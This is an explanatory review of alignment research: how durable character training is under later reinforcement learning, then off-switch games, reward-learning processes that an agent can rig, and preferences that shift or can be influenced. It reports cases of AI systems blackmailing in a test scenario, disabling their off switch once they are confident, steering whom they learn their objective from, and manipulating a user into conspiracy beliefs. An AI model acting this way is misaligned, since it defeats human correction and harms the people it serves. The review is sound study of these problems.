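Some developers now use *character training*, in which a model is trained to follow a written description of the character they want, often called a *constitution*. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well the effects of this training survive further reinforcement learning in gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

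Their constitutions contained rules about matters such as honesty, along with two preferences that served as markers. The model was to favour America, and to prefer six cheeses more common in America to six European ones. The original model rarely showed either preference, so the researchers could be fairly sure that any they found came from character training.

They first trained the model on documents that discussed the constitution, then on example answers that followed it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with another language model judging whether the answers fitted the constitution. By the end, the models almost always chose a listed cheese over a European one and an American company over a foreign one.

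The cheese preference mostly survived further reinforcement learning, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the new rewards did not oppose the constitution, and even when some of the training still rewarded following it. Later training that rewarded breaking the constitution's rules taught the models to break them, although some effects of character training remained.

That the cheese preference survived fits the maze results, because ordinary training tasks presumably seldom reward a model for changing which cheese it prefers. It is harder to explain why the preference for America eroded. Favouring a country may affect answers on many subjects, which would make training on other tasks more likely to disturb that preference.

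Another possible explanation is that further training pulls a model back toward its earlier habits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Ji and colleagues, who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to habits they learned in pretraining. But the original model didn't have the cheese preference either, so a general pull toward old habits should have weakened both.

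Giving the model reasons for its preferences didn't consistently make them last longer. One constitution listed the rules without a reason. In another, the reason to follow the rules was that the constitution assigned them. A third derived all the other rules from the preference for America. When asked about their choices, models trained on the last two gave the reasons they had learned, but no constitution consistently preserved the preferences better than the others. Khursheed and colleagues ran character training only once for each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

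### Why other studies found different results

Several other experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether character training lasts. Their methods were very different, and what the later training rewarded explains much of the apparent conflict.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report the most favourable result for the persistence of learned preferences in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on documents about the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's language model, and on stories about AI systems that behaved well. In a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail someone, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

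To see whether such gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave them all reinforcement learning in settings designed to make them less harmful. The benefits of the documents survived and added to those of the reinforcement learning. But the new rewards encouraged much the same behaviour as the documents, so this was an easy test of persistence. They also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encourages this.

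OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), by Korbak and colleagues, describes a test in which the later rewards had little to do with what the model had learned earlier. *Midtraining* is training on extra documents between pretraining and post-training. The researchers midtrained one version of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that faced a choice and behaved well. A second version trained on documents in which the systems behaved badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three were then post-trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

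On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three models still differed in the expected order. On a broader set of chat tests, the model trained on documents about good behaviour did no better overall than the one trained on documents about bad behaviour, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

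This is weak evidence that later training erased a general preference for good behaviour, because the documents may never have produced one. The improvement from stories about bad behaviour is especially hard to explain as a change in values. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents simply made AI safety more prominent to the model.

Model spec midtraining is a more targeted method that trains a model on documents explaining the behaviour its developer wants. Its creators' post, *Model spec midtraining*, reports that two models later given identical fine-tuning can acquire different values, depending on how the documents explained the behaviour in that fine-tuning. The earlier stage can therefore matter a great deal when the fine-tuning data fits more than one set of values.

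Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, confirmed this effect and then showed how easily it can be reversed. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading runs and can either follow a charter of rules or choose the cheapest option. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the cheapest.

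On new problems where profit and the charter conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. Similarly, a model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the profitable option 92% of the time, but only 46% when 2% of its fine-tuning examples favoured the charter.

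The 164 examples that favour profit, 2% of the total, are the only ones that distinguish between the two motives. The other 8,028 are equally compatible with both. A model that followed the charter everywhere would get all 164 wrong. The experiment shows that documents alone provide little protection when the only clear examples in later training contradict them. It doesn't show that a few bad examples can outweigh thousands of good ones. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter and another 10% favoured profit, both motives became weaker.

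The type of later training also mattered. In an experiment with a smaller model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% when the model then learned from ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when it then learned by reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. Neither kind of training gave the model a reason to prefer profit. A model therefore does not always keep what it learned first, even when later training does not conflict with it, as the preference for America also suggests.

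In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues instilled the character by reinforcement learning instead of documents, rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations across several fields. The resulting model resisted prompts meant to steer it toward harmful behaviour better than a comparable model did. This is different from persistence under further training, because a prompt changes the situation but not the model's parameters. Khursheed and colleagues report that such models also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a baseline, which is closer to the other tests, but the models could still have lost much of the original effect.

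The table sets out the main differences.

| What the earlier training used | What came later | Did the later stage favour the same behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents about Claude's constitution | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Yes | The gains lasted |
| Stories about AI systems | Training on mathematics, coding and reasoning | Mostly irrelevant | Differences remained only on questions close to the stories |
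| Documents about a trading charter | Ambiguous examples | Neutral | The model followed the charter 90% of the time |
| Documents about a trading charter | Ambiguous examples with 2% favouring profit | No | The model followed the charter 13% of the time |
| Documents, examples and rewards based on a constitution | Several kinds of reinforcement learning | Varied | The cheese preference mostly lasted, and the preference for America often eroded |
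| Rewards for beneficial behaviour | Harmful prompts and fine-tuning | No | The model resisted better than a baseline |

Khursheed and colleagues propose that the effects of character training lasted in some earlier studies because later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour. They also cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which the effects of training against covert rule-breaking weakened only slightly during further training on capabilities. The table broadly supports their explanation. Preferences weaken most when later training directly opposes them, but they can also fade when later training seems unrelated, and we can't yet predict which ones will.

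The studies also differ in whether they measure what a model says or what it does. After fine-tuning with the 164 conflicting examples, the model in Baines and colleagues' experiment still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have found almost no change, even though the model now usually chose profit.

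## What goes wrong when a system learns its objective while acting on it?

In the experiments so far, developers chose what a system would learn from. A system that keeps learning its objective while it acts can influence what it learns from, for example by deciding whom to ask. If it aims to score well on whatever objective it ends up with, it has a reason to steer its learning towards an objective that is easy to satisfy.

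### A probability distribution over reward functions

A system doesn't have to settle on one reward function. It can give each candidate *R* a probability, and revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes people:

$$P(R\mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'}P(\text{data}\mid R')\,P(R')}$$

The *prior*, *P(R)*, is the probability of *R* before the system has seen any data. *P(data | R)* comes from a model of how people would behave if *R* described what they want. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that we can also picture the learning process as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to choose its successor's values.

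*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Researchers now call such games *assistance games*. The robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and it learns what that involves. It doesn't take on the person's desires as its own, since a robot that wanted coffee for itself would be no use to someone who wants coffee.

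In one example, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. At first the robot considers every *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. It expects the person to make two staples if *θ* is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The person makes two staples. The robot now considers every *θ* between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, with an average of 1/6. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. At the average *θ*, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixture is worth 50.

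Uncertainty about the reward function only affects what a system should do if the system could still learn more. A robot with no more chances to learn can act on the average of the reward functions it considers possible and ignore how uncertain it is.

The person in this game also has a reason to teach. Suppose *θ* is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make the staples. But making one of each leads the robot to produce 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A learner that assumes people always act as they would alone therefore has the wrong model of this person.

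### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an act but doesn't know *U*, the act's value to a person. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. If the act doesn't happen, the value is 0.

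Suppose the act is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits and the person knows the act's value, she allows the act when it is worth 4 and presses the switch when it is worth −5, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 on average.

In general, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi_H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

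where *π_H(U)* is the chance that the person allows an act of value *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, this gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

The result holds only if the person's choice carries information. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

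### When the reason to defer fades

As the robot becomes more certain that the act is good, it gains less from waiting and can tolerate less human error. In the table, the act is still worth either +4 or −5. The last column shows how often the person could choose wrongly, for good and bad acts alike, before the robot would do better by acting at once.

| Chance that the act is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Gain from waiting | Highest tolerable error rate |
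|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Sometimes a system should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car already has the right destination, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

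They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi_H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

The derivative measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow the act as its value rises. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is what the robot would lose if she did so at random. As *σ²* shrinks to zero, the first term disappears, so any remaining chance that she overrules a good act makes waiting worse than acting.

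Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result for a system that learns from a person's stated preferences. If that person sometimes makes mistakes, the system will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities. An ordinary reward model outputs scores without estimating how far off they could be.

Designers can't avoid this by making a system less certain than its evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made it less valuable, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

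The game also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the first example, if the person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 1.96. A robot that could discover the act's exact value without her would get 2.4 by deciding for itself. Once a system has learned all it can from people, it no longer has a reason to let them overrule it, which researchers call the problem of *fully updated deference*.

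This would do little harm if the system had learned what people want. But even unlimited data can fit more than one reward function, and the system's starting assumptions may be wrong.

### A prior that rules out the truth

Suppose an act is worth −5, but the system initially assigns only a 1% probability to that value. The person chooses wrongly 5% of the time, and the system accounts for this. After she vetoes the act, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is harmful to about 16%. The expected value of acting is still about 2.55, so the system treats the veto as a probable mistake and goes ahead. A second, independent veto would raise the probability of harm to about 78%, and the system would stop.

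If the prior assigns zero probability to the true reward function, no number of vetoes will raise that probability. This can happen when designers omit something people care about from the features that the reward function can depend on.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in which errors in the reward function's form remove the system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. These errors are dangerous because the off switch is supposed to protect people from them. Carey argues for systems whose shutdown depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module being correct rather than the entire prior.

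That protection has a drawback. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. They also find that the robot does worse when its model of her is wrong, and look for ways it could detect the error. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. This is sensible because a robot with a wrong model will often misjudge when it can safely disobey.

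### When the system has private information

A person deciding whether to switch a system off may know her own preferences perfectly but not know what the system has seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) gives an example in which a perfectly rational person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. An AI assistant has code to do this that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

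| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code she is approving. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average result over all four cases is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. The four results are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75.

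In this example, the person benefits when the assistant bypasses her. But the numbers might not capture everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that a system could then avoid shutdown to maximise a payoff that represents only part of her preferences.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her all of it. But they also prove that giving the person more information, but not all of it, or letting the assistant send a slightly richer message, sometimes makes it best for the assistant to wait less often. Sharing everything relevant would be hard with a system that processes far more information than a person can read.

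*Human Control* (2023) proves that a system in an assistance game will shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to, if several conditions hold, including that the system knows what the person has observed.

### Learning processes that an agent can steer

In the off-switch game, the act has a fixed value and the person's decision is evidence about it. The robot can ignore that evidence, but it can't change the value. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents whose actions can affect which reward function they learn. In one example, an algorithm was supposed to ask a user for a secret password. It was indirectly rewarded when the user entered the right one, so it had a reason to tell the user the password.

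They define a *reward-learning process*, *ρ*, as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. An agent with policy *π*, and prior *ξ* over the environments it might be in, then maximises

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

The history appears twice on the right because it determines both how much reward each *R* gives and how likely each *R* is to be the one that counts. An agent can therefore increase *V* by doing well at its task or by making an easier task more likely.

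A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment settles the reward function and the agent can only discover it. Formally, there must be a rule *η* that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment *μ*, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The agent's history affects only its beliefs about which environment it is in.

A weaker condition is that the agent can't change what it expects to learn. The average reward function after a history *h* is

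$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

A process is *unriggable* if, from any point *h_m* in the interaction, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy. In other words,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

doesn't depend on *π*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

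| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

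When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the answer still depends on whom the child asks. No rule *η* can assign this family one reward function that fits both answers. It would have to assign the banker reward function, because the child is certain about banking after hearing "banker" from the mother, and also the doctor reward function, because the child is equally certain about medicine after hearing "doctor" from the father.

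With the third prior, the child knows both answers in advance. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to 1, so the child asks the mother, and in doing so chooses a reward function rather than learning one.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can also manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess. Normally, the agent gets a reward if its side wins. But before the coin lands, it can take an action that swaps the rewards, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins.

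The rewards for a white victory and a black victory each have a 50% chance of being the one that counts, whether or not the agent swaps. The average reward function therefore stays the same, and the process is unriggable. But swapping reverses the connection between the reward and the side the agent plays. Since losing a game of chess deliberately is much easier than winning one, an agent that would win half its games by trying could get the reward almost every time by swapping and then losing.

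Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process that makes the same predictions about what the agent will observe and gives the same average reward function after every history. The two processes also have the same optimal policies. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of possible environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always enough.

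The equivalent process can be a strange one. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, *η* can assign these reward functions, where *R_B* is the banker reward function and *R_D* the doctor one:

| Mother's answer, father's answer | Assigned reward function |
|---|---|
| Banker, banker | 1.5*R_B* − 0.5*R_D* |
| Doctor, doctor | 1.5*R_D* − 0.5*R_B* |
| One of each | 0.5*R_B* + 0.5*R_D* |

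If the mother says "banker", the first and third rows are equally likely, and their average is *R_B*, as it should be. But if both parents would say "banker", the child's true objective includes a penalty for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent mentioned.

The theorem also applies to the chess example, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which swapping and losing is still the best plan. An uninfluenceable learning process is therefore good only if the rule that connects the environment to the reward function is the one its designers intended.

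### Giving up reward under every objective

Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the banker reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Value under the doctor reward function | 0 | 1 |
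| Reward function the child ends up with | Banker | Doctor |
| Reward the child receives | 9 | 1 |

The child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father is better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*.

They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The best policy for a particular riggable process may not do so either, but they prove that we can always replace the process's reward functions, keeping the rest of its structure, so that the best policy does.

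Tests for coherent preferences would not detect the problem, because the child's choices maximise a single function of the history, which gives 9 to asking the mother and 1 to asking the father. Those choices are as complete and transitive as any reward maximiser's. The problem is that this function combines what the child wants with how the child came to want it.

### What people would have said

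Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what it says.
- Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own.
- Maximise the reward that someone would have written in this envelope if we had never turned you on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but that tells it nothing about what the person would have written.

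The third instruction works because it fixes the reward function by a *counterfactual*, a fact about what would have happened otherwise. To apply it generally, designers choose a default policy *π*₀. In each environment, the probability of a reward function is the one the original process would have given it if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R\mid\eta,\mu) = \sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

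The researchers tested this in a small grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north of a simulated robot's starting position, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the robot's reward, and the robot learns its objective from the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, the banker and doctor reward functions each keep a probability of one half. The default policy is to visit the mother, so the counterfactual robot treats her answer as correct. They trained both robots by trial and error and scored both by the mother's answer.

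| The robot's prior | Ordinary robot | Its true reward | Counterfactual robot | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
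| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary robot knows what the mother will say but still has to visit her, because only her actual answer changes its reward function. The visit wastes four turns under both objectives.

The second row is the most worrying. The ordinary robot can predict that both parents would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids asking them. Without asking, it expects half the banker's reward, or 4.9 after the deduction for one turn. If it asked, it could get less than 1.

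In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it pursues the wrong career.

These experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning can find the behaviour the theory predicts, but not how often this would happen in practice. The counterfactual robot scores higher partly because the scoring treats the answer under the robot's default policy as the correct one.

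### What the remedy requires

Designers have to decide in advance whose answer counts and under what circumstances, and the system then has to work out what that answer would have been. In the grid, the robot can walk over and ask the mother. In the envelope example, the system needs the message that someone would have written if it had stayed off. Nobody will ever write that message, so the system has to rely on its own model of people, and nobody can check the result directly.

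Armstrong and colleagues point out that even "asking a parent" requires the designers to define "asking" and "parent". If the definitions are loose, the system could satisfy them by recording itself imitating the mother's voice.

Preventing rigging also makes mistakes harder to correct. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the people who modify it. To prevent this, designers must get the process right beforehand, which is difficult for the same reasons they wanted the system to learn its objective. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

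A counterfactual answer may also be out of date. Suppose a medical system discovers that a treatment has a serious side effect. If its objective is what doctors would have said had it never been turned on, it has to follow the advice of people who don't know about the side effect. A broad objective, such as keeping patients healthy, would avoid this, because the system could use its discovery to pursue that objective. The solution is less clear when the system's work changes what people want, not just what they know.

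A simpler precaution is to finish learning the reward function before optimising it. Standard RLHF does this within each round of training. The reward model stays fixed while the language model learns, so the language model can't raise its score by changing the reward model. But the reward model's errors also persist throughout the round. Developers can correct some of them by collecting new comparisons of the language model's latest answers and training a new reward model. Those answers influence the new reward model, but training doesn't reward the language model for that influence as long as each round counts only scores from the current reward model. If developers instead trained a system to maximise its total reward across several rounds, it would have an incentive to steer the feedback.

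## Which preferences should a system follow when people's preferences change?

When developers collect new comparisons, some answers will contradict earlier ones from the same people. Those people may have changed their minds, or they may have the same preferences and have chosen differently by chance. A reward model should follow real changes but average out the noise, so developers need a way to tell the two apart.

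In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

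On the repeated pairs, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the same person's usual answer, depending on the pair. People were less consistent on pairs they found harder. Keswani and colleagues argue from this that the inconsistency isn't just random noise, but random noise would produce the same pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a fixed score gap of 2.8 points between two options picks the lower-scoring one about 6% of the time, and about 20% of the time if the gap is 1.4 points. People whose preferences never changed could therefore have given all of these answers.

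The trend over time is better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models made the same predictions. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, whereas constant noise would reduce agreement equally at every gap. But the correlation between agreement and gap length was only −0.12, so most of the disagreement had little to do with the time between sessions.

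Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. The researchers compared people whose repeated answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median with people for whom both were more stable. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Some of this gap is inevitable, because no model can predict random answers. But in three of four tests, the error for the unstable group also grew with the number of comparisons since training, so either their preferences were changing or they were becoming more careless.

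Even when a change is real, it can be unclear which answers to trust. The 196 people who gave the steadiest answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. A developer should prefer their earlier answers if they were tired, but their later ones if they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

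### When people learn something new

People sometimes revise a judgement because they have learned more. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot's answer immediately, then again after the extension detects a related email. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Forty of the trust ratings changed, 32 of them downward.

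The statistical evidence for a fall in trust is weak. The p-value was 0.045, but the researchers tested five kinds of rating, and a standard correction for five tests would require a value below 0.01. The interviews better explain why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. She presumably wanted accurate information all along, so only her beliefs had changed, and a system that followed her first rating would be relying on a false belief.

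People can also learn which options they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone with a fixed reward function get better at choosing. They consider two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[R^*(a^*)-R^*(a_t)\right]\leq f(T), \qquad \frac{f(T)}{T}\to 0$$

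Here *R\** is the person's true reward function, *a\** is the best action, and *a_t* is the action they take at step *t*. If *f(T)* is the square root of *T*, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and at most 0.01 after 10,000.

An observer can recommend good options to such a person by copying their last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the recommendations' total shortfall is at most 1 + *f(T)*. But the observer can't learn how much the person likes the other options, as is the case with optimal behaviour in general. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of inferring the full reward function, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

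A learner who keeps making some mistakes reveals more. The paper's second kind of learner is noisily rational, and their estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. The observer can work backwards from how often they choose each option:

$$R_t(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log p_t(a)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\right]+c$$

where *p_t(a)* is the share of past choices that were *a*, *n* is the number of options, and *c* is a constant that doesn't affect choices. If *β* is 1 and someone chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, thrillers are worth about 1 more. The choices they made before they knew their own tastes count for less as later ones accumulate. The average error of these estimates tends to zero, but the observer must know *β*, and the estimates are less reliable for options the person rarely chooses.

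Averaging a person's choices over time can fail badly if their tastes really change. Suppose someone choosing between comedies and thrillers picks comedies 90% of the time one year and thrillers 90% of the time the next. An observer who averaged the two years would get 50% for each genre and conclude that the person had no preference.

### Giving recent answers more weight

Keswani and colleagues mention a method by Son and colleagues that gives recent choices more weight in preference training. A simple version would multiply a choice's weight by 0.9 each time the person makes a new choice. After 20 new choices, all the earlier ones together would have about 12% of the total weight, so the system could follow a change of taste quickly.

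But the system discards useful information when the person's preferences haven't changed. With these weights, its estimate is as noisy as an ordinary average of 19 choices. If someone chooses thrillers 73% of the time, the typical error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 equally weighted choices. Developers can reduce the noise by making the weights fall more slowly, but then the system takes longer to respond to a real change.

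Recency weighting also assumes that the latest preferences are the right ones to follow. Following them would be a mistake if people were tired, and a worse one if the system itself had caused the change, since it could then get a high score by making people easier to please.

### Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better by refusing any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. To analyse such cases, they extend the Markov decision process to include changes in the person. A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP) consists of:

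- a set of situations *s* and a set of actions *a*, as before;
- a set *Θ* of *cognitive states* *θ*, which include anything that affects the person's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
- the probability that an action in situation *s* and cognitive state *θ* leads to *s′* and *θ′*;
- a reward function *R_θ* for each cognitive state.

Each reward function scores every possible action, including actions taken when the person is in a different cognitive state. Alice can therefore judge today what the assistant should do when she has a craving.

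Suppose the system plans for *H* steps. A policy is optimal for a cognitive state *θ* if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when *R_θ* is used to score every step, even those where the person is in a different state. If one policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach, the system can follow it without choosing which state's reward function to use. Otherwise, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*.

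Designers could instead treat the person's cognitive state as part of the situation, which would turn the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward function. But they would still have to decide which cognitive state to use when scoring each action. Carroll and colleagues show that the obvious choice, the person's state at the time, can lead to manipulation.

### The conspiracy example

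In their example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state.

| Bob's state when judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the system always shows Bob conspiracy theories, he scores the first step at −100 because he is still in his original state. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, so he scores that step and every later one at 100. The total over *H* steps is 100*H* − 200, compared with 10*H* for doing nothing, so influencing Bob gives a higher total if the system plans for at least three steps.

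Over three steps, the best plan depends on which version of Bob scores it:

| Plan | Bob at each moment | Bob at the start | Bob at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

*Real-time reward* scores each step by the person's judgement at the time. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this, because they usually count each click when it happens. A click counts the same whether the system got it by finding something the user wanted or by changing what the user wants.

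### Freezing someone's preferences

The *initial reward* approach, which uses Bob's original judgement throughout, would protect him in this case. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later stopped being a conspiracy theorist, the system would turn him back into one against his wishes.

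Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They describe how it might work in Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. In their version, the person at first cares only about the score and carrying plates, but comes to enjoy any task they do. Under initial reward, the robot would stop the person from picking up an onion, even when doing so would help the team, because they might come to like carrying onions and do less of what they liked at the start. Under real-time reward, the robot might instead block the plates until the person gave up and learned to like onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so the person would have more deliveries to enjoy.

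Regularly training a new reward model doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in. If the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories in the next round of feedback.

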